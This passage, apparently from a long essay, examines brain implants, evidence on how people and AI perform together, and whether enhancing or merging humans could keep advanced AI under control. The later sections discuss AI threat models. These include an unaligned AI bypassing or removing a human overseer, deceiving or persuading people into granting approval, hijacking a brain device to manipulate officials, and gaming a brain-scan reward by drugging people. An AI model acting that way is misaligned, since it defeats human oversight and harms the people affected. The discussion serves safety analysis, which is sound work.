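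Off-label use could be a way round this. Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, a doctor may generally use it for another, although the manufacturer may not promote that use. A surgeon could legally give a healthy client an implant approved for ALS. The surgeon would risk a lawsuit if something went wrong, and few hospitals would probably allow the operation. This is not yet possible with Neuralink's device, which is available only to people in trials.

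The client would also have to pay. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, covers what is reasonable and necessary to treat an illness or injury or to improve a malformed part of the body. That does not include giving a healthy person a faster way to use a computer. Patients may not be covered either, because the FDA judges only safety and effectiveness, and insurers decide separately what to cover. In 2025, China's national insurance agency began to address this by creating standard price categories for fitting and removing brain interfaces. These make it easier for hospitals to charge but do not guarantee that insurance will pay.

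Implants also need maintenance after they are sold. In 2020 the US company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting its retinal implants, which had given more than 350 blind people a crude form of vision. Some were left with failing equipment that nobody would repair. A healthy buyer would also depend on the manufacturer for software, spare parts and security updates.

The most likely path to enhancement is therefore gradual. Companies may move from treating complete paralysis to treating milder weakness, and from severe memory loss to the ordinary forgetfulness of old age. Each new group would have a condition to treat but would benefit less, making the risks of surgery harder to justify. Safer operations could justify treating milder conditions, which is one reason Synchron's route through a vein and Neuralink's method of leaving the dura intact matter beyond their first patients.

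### Whether an implant has improved a healthy person

No brain implant has yet been shown to take a healthy person beyond normal ability. The memory prostheses did not help the few patients whose memory was intact, and T15 speaks at a third of the normal rate. The best candidate is Neuralink's record of 11.32 BPS, which is slightly above the 10 or so that its engineers managed with a mouse in 2024. But the company measured both figures itself, and the first is a record while the second is a typical score. Even if a paralysed person can click on squares faster than most people, a healthy person with the same implant might do no better than with their hand.

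At least one healthy person has tried a brain implant. In 2014 the American neurologist Phil Kennedy, who had built some of the earliest speech implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to place electrodes in his own speech cortex. He wanted recordings from someone who could confirm which sounds they were making. He lost the ability to speak after the operation but recovered and collected some data. The implant gave him no new ability. The wound did not heal properly, and surgeons removed the electronics a few months later.

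Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, came closer to an enhancement without a brain implant. In 2002 surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in his arm, where it stayed for about three months. He connected the array to ultrasonic sensors on a cap, and it stimulated the nerve more often as an object came nearer. Blindfolded, he could use the pulses to judge distances and move around. People do not normally have an ultrasonic sense, so this was an enhancement of a kind, though a blindfolded person could get much the same information from a cap that vibrates against the skin.

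## AI as an external aid to thought: what people and machines achieve together

Hundreds of millions of people already augment their thinking without surgery by asking an AI system questions on a screen. Licklider and Engelbart hoped for this kind of partnership in the 1960s. Its results are the best available guide to what a brain link to AI could achieve, because the link would also combine people and AI, but connect them more directly.

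### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

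Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily find the information in it, and accepts what he reads without question. He also wrote each entry because he had accepted it as true, though they were less sure that this was necessary. They thought the internet would fail several of these tests for most people.

Clark and Chalmers also give an example from Tetris. A player can rotate a falling shape by pressing a button in about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. They argue that if rotating the shape with the implant counts as thinking,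 rotating it with the button should too, since the main difference is that one happens inside the head and the other outside.

They also considered the objection that Inga's memory has a much faster connection to the rest of her mind than Otto's notebook has. They replied with the example of Lucy, whose memory has a poor connection because of an oddity in her brain. She still believes what she remembers, provided she can retrieve it without a struggle. If they are right, Musk has a point when he calls people with phones cyborgs, but a faster connection does not make a device part of the mind.

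Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that a tool can cause thinking without being part of it, just as a nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. They propose that thinking must involve states that have meaning of their own, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people agree on what words stand for. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

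The joke is a less effective argument than the example of the nerve and the muscle. As Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a single neuron does not think either, yet it can be part of a system that does. But Adams and Aizawa are right that constant use and trust are not enough to make an object part of someone's mind. Otherwise, a rock that someone always carried and trusted would be part of their memory. Neither view gives much support to the argument for merging with AI. On Clark and Chalmers's view, moving a chip inside the skull does not by itself make it more a part of its owner, while on Adams and Aizawa's, even an implant might be only a tool.

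### A notebook that writes its own entries

Unlike Otto's notebook, a chatbot produces text that its user has never seen, let alone accepted as true. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark still thinks people can build such systems into their thinking, as they did with writing, but he wants them to learn better habits for deciding what to trust. One of his hopeful examples is the board game Go, where human players tried more original moves after a program had beaten the best of them.

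Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They connected a version of GPT-3.5 to a store of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. When a user typed a question, an app searched the store and pasted the most relevant passages into the prompt. They concluded that the store was probably not an extension of the model, because the app did the looking up, whereas Otto decides to open his notebook. They add in a footnote that they do not all give this difference the same weight.

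The difference matters for people too. Someone who asks a chatbot for an address resembles Otto, while someone whose word processor finishes their sentences unasked is closer to Digital Andy. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo coined "midtended" in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes.

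Automatic acceptance is the notebook feature that causes the most trouble when the tool is a chatbot. A user who accepts everything the chatbot writes comes close to merging with it in Clark and Chalmers's sense, but adds nothing to its answers.

### Chess with a computer partner

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together, and every game has a clear result. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov at what he called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that they drew because the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

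In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the 16- and 32-processor versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, both went out early. With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

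Four days later two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game as

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the opponent's lead in rating points. Against a grandmaster rated 2500, the stronger of the two could expect less than one point from a hundred games without a computer. In a passage that HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes, Kasparov credited their skill at making the computers look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process.

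This was a single tournament, and later ones gave mixed results. A team running Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In the qualifying round of the sixth, in 2007, the program Rybka came first playing alone on 32 processors. The same machine finished only sixth in the final, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. People could still improve on the best engine in 2007, although by then it was an advantage to have written the engine. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, and his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the standard openings.

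In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes an earlier game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that reached a position from a well-known opening book. The book gave a move that won a pawn, and engines of the time favoured it. But the extra pawn was worthless because the other side could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He had knowledge the engines lacked and recognised when to use it.

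Edwards writes that this changed within about two years, when engines began to evaluate positions with neural networks instead of relying mainly on brute calculation. He won the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game of the final, he had a plan he believed the engines could not find, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. The game was drawn after 119 moves. When he checked the favourite games of his youth with the new engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of those games.

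There is now very little room for human help in correspondence chess, and strong tournaments sometimes end without a single win. Human help could still improve the analysis without changing the results, because two nearly perfect players will usually draw. One commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* says that players still search opening books for mistakes that engines do not easily spot, though they need far more time than an engine playing alone.

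### When a person improves on the machine

A person adds value to a machine's answers only if they know something the machine lacks and can tell when to overrule it. Suppose that the machine alone gives the right answer in a share *a* of cases. A person checks its answers, corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, and wrongly changes a share *w* of its right answers. Together they are right in a share

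*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

of cases. The person helps only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Take someone who corrects half of the machine's mistakes and spoils only 5% of its right answers. Out of 100 cases, the results are:

| Machine right alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 3.5 | 81.5 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 94.55 |

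The same person greatly improves the results of the weakest machine, barely changes those of the middle one, and worsens those of the best. To improve on a machine that is right 99% of the time, the person would have to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The example favors the person, because a very good machine's remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice.

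The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A doctor who prevents one fatal error may be worth having even if the doctor causes several harmless ones. People also decide what counts as a good answer, which a chess player never has to do.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse, which would place its average performance at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo performances.

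The results behind this average fit the calculation above. Working together produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations where people alone were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. It produced losses on tasks that required a decision, such as spotting fake reviews, and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that required people to create something. However, only about a tenth of the effects came from creation tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, so AI can be a useful aid even when a person using it does worse than the AI alone.

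Most of those experiments came before people had conversational AI systems, and the results of newer studies are mixed. In 2025 Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This supports the finding that creative work benefits, but the experiment included no proposals that AI wrote alone, so it cannot show what the people added.

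In a study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues compared people using AI with the AI alone. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, which was no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Users often left out details the model needed or did not pick the right suggestion out of its answer.

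That experiment used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced. A newer model might narrow the gap by asking better questions to get the missing details from its user. But people also find it harder to improve on models that make fewer mistakes. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much better today's human-AI teams are than people alone, though they still give reason to doubt that a good model and a capable person automatically make a good team.

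### More code, fewer finished products

Some of the most recent evidence comes from software development, where people use AI heavily and their work leaves records. In early 2025 the research organisation METR randomly assigned 246 tasks from 16 experienced developers to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026 METR estimated that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty range included no gain. Some developers had also refused to do certain tasks without AI, which probably led METR to underestimate the time saved.

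The mistaken belief in the first experiment matters as much as the delay, because a person who cannot tell whether the machine is helping will have trouble deciding when to overrule it.

Larger numbers do not settle how much developers gain, since they depend on what researchers count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads had not risen to match. The calculation from Licklider's working hours suggests one explanation. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, making that part 2.8 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of

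1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The rest of the job includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it. This is only an illustration, because more activity is not the same as faster work, and some of the extra code may have had little use. The flat downloads also suggest a limit outside the developers' control, since users have only so much time to try new programs.

### Lost skill and reduced effort

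People who rely on AI for a task may also become worse at doing it without AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

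If reliance on AI caused the whole drop, it reduced the doctors' ability to find these growths by about a fifth within months. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The study is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect, though it is a good reason to run a randomised trial.

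Experiments can more easily show whether using AI affects learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, but in an exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. Engineers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

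Writing shows a similar loss of effort. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine, or with no help, while an EEG headset recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The chatbot users also had weaker links between activity in different parts of the brain. Headlines about damaged brains exaggerated the findings, because an easier task should produce less brain activity, and only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the groups changed tools.

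*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students helped by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to plan and monitor their own work. It also cites studies in which AI improved students' thinking by a small to medium amount, for example by offering other viewpoints or options to compare. The effect seems to depend on whether the tool replaces students' effort or requires it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) similarly warn that generative AI is likely to leave students less active, even if tools can be part of thinking, as the extended mind view allows.

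People still need a skill to check a machine that does the work for them. A defender of Otto could reply that losing the skill does no harm while the tool is always at hand, and few people regret that they can no longer extract square roots on paper. But if the person in the table whose machine is right 90% of the time gets out of practice and corrects 30% of its mistakes instead of 50%, the pair will be right in 88.5% of cases, which is worse than the machine alone.

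### What a closer link to the brain would change

Few of these failures came from a slow connection between person and machine. Correspondence players have days to consult their engines, and they still struggle to improve on the engines' analysis. An implant that showed Edwards that analysis in a millisecond would not have made it any better. The developers who misjudged whether AI was helping them had a keyboard, a screen and as much time as they wanted.

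The medical experiment provides the best argument for a closer link between people and AI. Users left out symptoms, and a device that could read what they felt might have supplied them. It would have to recognise pain or dizziness rather than the words the user chose to say, which present speech implants do not do. A thermometer, a camera or a chatbot that asked more questions would get some of the same information without surgery.

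When the person is the weaker partner, a faster link to the AI might speed up the team without making it more accurate. It could also pressure the person to stop checking the AI's work, which raises the question of who is in control once people are the slow part of the system.

A closer link might make the machine harder to overrule. Someone reading text on a screen knows it came from outside their own mind, and can stop and doubt it. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel by Maureen McHugh in which a man connects his brain to a computer system and asks it the time. The answer appears among his thoughts, and he wonders, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" An implant that worked this way would meet the condition of automatic acceptance better than any notebook. To keep using their own judgement, its owner would need a signal marking the machine's contributions, and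 would have to keep noticing it after years of finding the answers correct.

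## Would augmented or merged humans keep control of advanced AI?

Someone who can tell a machine's suggestions from their own thoughts can still reject the bad ones, but this would protect them much less against an AI system that was smarter than they were and had different aims. Supporters of augmentation have proposed three ways of dealing with such a system: enhancing people until they can keep pace with it, merging with it so that it shares human aims, or using neurotechnology to help align it. niplav takes this division from an earlier essay by Robert Long. The proposals need different devices, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

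### Enhancing people to keep pace

In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the engineer Trent McConaghy wants to develop brain interfaces as fast as possible because he rejects the alternatives. He thinks people are too gullible to keep a superintelligence confined, that nobody can slow AI down, and that AI would still overtake people if everyone sped it up. Users keep finding ways round the restrictions that developers add after training. He asks whether people could align something a thousand times smarter than they are, and suggests starting with a system at their own level. He thinks people need a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which human minds could match an AI.

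He imagines a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of the biological brain, though a slow connection would limit it at first. Healthy customers would begin with smart glasses and silent messaging, then want something better once patients with implants began to outperform them. Western governments would allow the implant operations because they feared AI, or smaller countries would allow them first. With each new generation of devices, the silicon would do more of the thinking, until it could work without the biological brain and replaced it.

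A co-brain with 100 times its owner's computing power is itself an advanced AI system that somebody would have to align. If developers knew how to do that, they could also align an AI outside the skull. McConaghy could reply that the co-brain would grow by small upgrades, so its owner could correct each mistake early. This is the strongest part of his case, but it requires upgrades slow enough for a person to check, and he also thinks nobody can slow AI down.

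In *Cause Area*, Milan Cvitkovic suggests enhancement devices that would warn users of a bias in their reasoning, show them which memories support a belief, or prevent an unwanted emotional reaction. These would not make anyone a match for a superintelligence, but they might help people decide more sensibly whether and how to build one. Cvitkovic also imagines reliable lie detection, which would let companies that make the hardware for advanced AI sell it only to customers who had passed a test showing that they would not build certain dangerous systems. He admits that one defector might be enough to cause disaster. Every important seller would therefore have to require the test, and it would have to work on people with a strong reason to beat it.

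### Merging so that AI shares human aims

In a merger based on shared processing, the human part could supply the goals. niplav describes an AI system that shows a person possible outcomes while an implant reads how desirable the person finds each one. The AI then looks for ways to reach the highest-rated outcomes. Another version lets the person follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and object to dangerous steps. Cvitkovic describes hybrids in which circuits in real human brains make the key decisions, and thinks this may be part of what Neuralink means by merging.

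These designs are attractive because nobody would have to write human values down; the AI could consult a brain that already has them. But the implant would have to find those values, and niplav doubts that the brain keeps its final goals separate from the plans and habits that serve them. For example, a parent may want money only to pay for a child's treatment. An AI that mistook money for the parent's final goal could decide that the treatment was a waste.

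Cvitkovic also points out that "human values" might belong to a collection of minds rather than to any one brain, and could even contradict what some individuals want. An AI system that shared a single owner's aims would be safe for that owner but might not be safe for anyone else.

### Using neurotechnology to help align AI

Researchers could use neurotechnology to help align AI without anyone merging with it. Developers now teach AI systems what people want mostly through text and ratings, which capture only part of human judgement. Cvitkovic suggests that brain scanners might detect a moral intuition, or uncertainty about one, before the person has put it into words or rationalized it. Scanners might also measure well-being more accurately than people can remember or predict it. A few thousand volunteers could supply such data, and the healthy ones would not need implants.

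However, a brain measurement can be a dangerous target for an AI. An AI rewarded whenever a scanner shows contentment might learn to produce that reading by drugging people or stimulating their brains. Cvitkovic recognises this risk. He also suggests training models to predict how each of many different people would judge a case. The models could then act as a "moral parliament" for an advanced AI, because real people would be too slow.

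Some early evidence comes from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which reviews eight ways to make AI safer by studying the brain. One is to train a neural network to imitate brain activity, in the hope that it will become as hard as a brain to fool with slightly altered pictures. Mineault and colleagues tested the principle by having one network learn from another, which stood in for the brain and which they had already made resistant to such pictures.

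With the smallest set of training examples, the second network got 45% of doctored examples right after ordinary training and 62% when it also learned to copy the resistant network's internal activity. Training it directly on doctored examples worked better, at 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In another test, noise in the copied activity reduced the benefit, and enough noise removed it. Real brain recordings are noisy, so this approach looks weak, at least for resisting doctored inputs. Alignment also involves much more than that kind of resistance.

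A commenter on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* raised a different objection. A chatbot may give a false answer because it is trying to deceive, or because the question has led it to play a character who would give that answer. If researchers defined lying by what happens in a lying human's brain, they might catch only the deliberate deception. They could instead define deception by its effect on the listener and correct both kinds of false answer. The commenter was not sure how convincing this argument was, but it at least shows that some alignment work can proceed without brain data.

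Neurotechnology could also make AI more dangerous through what Michael Bain and Allan McCay call the "neural democratisation of AI". Better brain recordings would lead to better models of the brain, which AI developers could use to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford the most advanced AI, and regulators would have more developers to watch. In *Neurotechnology, neural democratisation and AI safety*, McCay (2026) leaves open whether brain research will advance AI that much. He cites an experiment in which a user's EEG improved a language model's performance by changing which words it gave most weight to, but this falls far short of showing that brain data could make frontier models cheap.

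The most ambitious aid to alignment would be a working copy of a human brain in software. Bostrom gave three reasons to think such emulations would be safer than other advanced AI, and Mineault and colleagues find a weakness in each. People might understand a copy of a person, but perhaps not one that thought thousands of times faster. The copy would inherit human values, but these include aggression and the desire for power. Its developers would need expensive scanning equipment, so others could anticipate its arrival, unless early rough copies helped to build better ones quickly. Mineault and colleagues add that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives to be worth having.

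In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours comparing such ideas, as *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes. They sorted them into six groups:

- extracting knowledge and values from brain recordings;
- enhancing people in general;
- studying how people form values;
- "cyborgism", in which human and machine thinking alternate;
- whole-brain emulation;
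- using brain signals to reward an AI for good behaviour.

The approaches that the participants expected to help alignment most were generally also the least feasible and the slowest. Cyborgism, the group closest to a merger, was an exception because they ranked it as slow and difficult but did not expect a large benefit. These rankings are weak evidence, since 16 people made them in one afternoon and the organisers ranked the costs when nobody else volunteered. But the participants were interested in neurotechnology, and even they did not think merging was a promising approach.

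### Whether a merger would make an unaligned AI safe

Suppose an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, and a person linked to its circuits can block its plans. niplav argues that the AI then has a reason to bypass the person, since it will achieve more of its goal if nobody can interfere. The more control the link gives the person, the stronger this reason becomes. The person could also be removed even if the AI is not hostile, because once the AI is better than the person at every part of a task, a company that removes the person will work faster than one that does not.

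Engineers could try to make the human part indispensable, for instance with hardware that does nothing until it receives a signal from a living brain. A law could also require human approval for important decisions. Both might help for a time, but the control would come from the hardware lock or the law rather than from the merger, and a person could send the signal just as well with an ordinary button as with an implant. A system cleverer than that person could also persuade or deceive them into sending it.

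niplav's argument also assumes that the AI pursues its goal as far as it can. A system content with a modest result would have less reason to remove anyone. niplav concedes that this would avoid the problem but says that nobody has worked out exactly how to specify such a system. Cvitkovic offers another reply. He accepts the common view that hybrids of people and AI will eventually lose to pure AI systems, but thinks they could be useful during the early stages, when a few decisions might set the course for everything that follows. A temporary hybrid could be valuable if people used the time to make later systems safe.

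The second difficulty for a merger is niplav's earlier point that AI progress cancels out a fixed gain in human speed. If a link makes people *k* times faster and AI systems double their speed every *T* years, the AI regains its old lead after

*T* log₂ *k*

years. Even McConaghy's hundredfold gain lasts for only 6.6 doublings, which is less than seven years if AI speed doubles annually.

This calculation is less damaging if people need to reach a certain speed only once. Someone who can read an AI's reasoning as it happens may catch a plan they would otherwise discover too late, and the discovery stays useful after the AI has sped up. The implants might also keep improving, and the outcome would then depend on whether they improved as quickly as AI.

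A merger also gives an AI a way into the brain. niplav suggests that people have some defences against manipulation through speech because their ancestors faced manipulative neighbours, but those ancestors never had to resist an attack on their neurons. Cvitkovic gives the example of a device that helps government officials control their impulses. An AI that took over the device could make them more reckless or vengeful during an international crisis.

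A supporter of merging could answer that the device should only read brain activity. This would remove most of the danger, but an AI with access to its user's brain activity could still learn which arguments worked on them. A read-only device would also allow little merging, because shared processing requires information to travel in both directions. Cvitkovic gives a stronger reply: an AI clever enough to use such a device might be able to manipulate people fatally without it, in which case the implant would add little to the danger. The implant would matter most with AI systems that were dangerous but not yet persuasive enough to do this without it.

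These difficulties all concern an AI that is not aligned. If the AI is already aligned, niplav notes, developers must have made it safe by some means other than the merger, and it would also be safe to use through a keyboard.

Musk, who fears that people will become like house cats to AI, could accept this and still want a merger. An aligned AI might protect and provide for people while making every important decision itself, and a merger could give them more say. That is a good reason to merge, but it assumes the AI has already been aligned by other means. The merger might instead be the method of alignment, with a human brain correcting the AI from its first day. The correction would have to work before the AI could get around it, and nobody has described in detail how to do that.

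### A race between electrodes and software

Both enhancement and merger depend on how soon the devices arrive. Progress in neurotechnology is often measured by the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that the 2011 estimate was 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, based on 56 studies. The 2011 paper's projection of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years has largely come true.

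A reasonable target for an ambitious interface is a million neurons, the number that DARPA set for its NESD programme. If the count doubles every *T* years, growing from *N*₀ to a million takes

*T* log₂(1,000,000 / *N*₀)

years. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the present record for electrodes at several thousand neurons. Starting from 5,000 means another 7.6 doublings. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 channels, and if each picked up one neuron, it would need 10 doublings.

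Researchers have revised their estimates of the doubling time several times. Patrick Mineault fitted a curve to the data in a 2021 blog post, *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, and found that progress seemed to be speeding up, with a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then tried slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Mineault and colleagues later used a larger collection of papers and got 5.2 years.

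| Estimate | Doubling time | Years to a million from 5,000 neurons | Years to a million from 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 57 | 74 |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 years | 46 | 60 |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | 5.2 years | 40 | 52 |
| Mineault's blog post, 2021 | 3.6 years | 28 | 36 |

Mineault's 2021 curve reached a million neurons even sooner, by 2045, because he assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking. His 2024 estimate of the doubling time was longer, which counts against that assumption. With a doubling time of 5.2 years, electrodes would reach a million neurons around 2066.

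METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the two models nine months apart in 2025. METR later found that its method had made recent values up to 20% too high. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time doubles about every four months. The best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

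At that pace, the length of task AI systems can complete would double about 15 times while the number of recorded neurons doubled once. AI progress may well slow down before then, but even at a tenth of the present pace, task length would double every 40 months, or 3.3 years, compared with 5.2 years for recorded neurons.

Neither unit measures intelligence, and twice as many neurons would not make an implant twice as useful. Stevenson and Kording tested how well software could predict a neuron's firing from the activity of its neighbours. Musacchio explains that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 5,000 neurons to a million takes about 7.6 doublings. If implants behaved the same way, each doubling would add the same benefit but be harder to build than the last. The study did not measure how much an implant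 helps a person, and a device might become far more useful past some threshold, though nobody has found one.

### What could change the forecast

Optical imaging could prove the forecast far too pessimistic. Researchers can make neurons glow when they are active and film them through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such imaging already covers about a million cortical neurons in mice, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons recorded this way doubles every 1.6 years. At that rate, it would reach the human brain's 86 billion neurons in about 26 years, around 2052.

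*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from *N* neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) gives an early example. At the time, electrodes could follow about 250 neurons with timing finer than a millisecond, while a microscope could follow about 100,000 in a young zebrafish but took 1.25 seconds per image, far too slow for a decoder like T15's. Young zebrafish are also transparent, whereas human brain tissue scatters light, and doctors would first have to get the glowing molecules that the microscope detects into a person's neurons.

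Electrodes may meet physical limits before they can record a million neurons, because they displace and damage tissue. Neuroscientists use the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. One estimate puts it at about 200 for the Utah array and 2.5 for a newer research probe. At those rates, recording a million neurons would destroy about 200 million others with the Utah array, or 2.5 million with the newer probe. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes present numbers as unacceptable for recording a whole brain and favours light and ultrasound, which cause less damage.

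AI could also speed up the neuroscience. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes a paralysed monkey that walked again in 2016 using a device that turned its brain activity into stimulation. The essay credits software that decoded the activity in real time, and says that AI has contributed to a growing share of advances since. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI has also helped cut the cost of tracing one neuron for maps of the brain's wiring, from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. If AI made electrode research ten times faster, reaching a million neurons would take four years instead of 40.

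The possibility that AI will speed up neuroscience is the best reason to distrust the table, but advanced AI would still come before augmentation. An AI system that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would already be very advanced, so people would be using it to catch up with it. It could do less to shorten the wait for safety results, because these depend on following participants over time. Neuralink's LINK trial expects each participant to take part for about two years.

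Even a successful device takes a long time to spread. Cvitkovic compared the histories of brain stimulators, cochlear implants, drugs, laser eye surgery and other inventions. He concluded that no neurotechnology had come into wide use within ten years of its first demonstration in people, and that 30 years was a reasonable average. Counting from Neuralink's first patient in 2024, that would mean wide use in 2034 at the earliest and 2054 on average. He was more hopeful about AI safety, and thought a determined effort could produce something useful for it in 10 to 20 years.

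AE Studio, a consulting firm, has decided that augmentation is too slow. It originally planned to spend its profits on brain interfaces that would help people solve problems such as alignment. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, the firm says it switched to working on alignment directly because advanced AI seemed to be coming sooner.

### Smarter people and a halt to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that augmented humans would lose the race with AI, and compare them to cyborg horses competing with the Model T. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they imagine a person who can download experiences from the internet and control ten computers by thought. An AI might do the same thing ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. They call trying to keep up "doomed", but they still want humanity to pursue augmentation. They propose halting AI research and development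 and using the time to make people smart enough to find a way out.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* takes the view that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers are not intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Some researchers hope to hand the problem to AI, but they would then need to judge the AI's answer.

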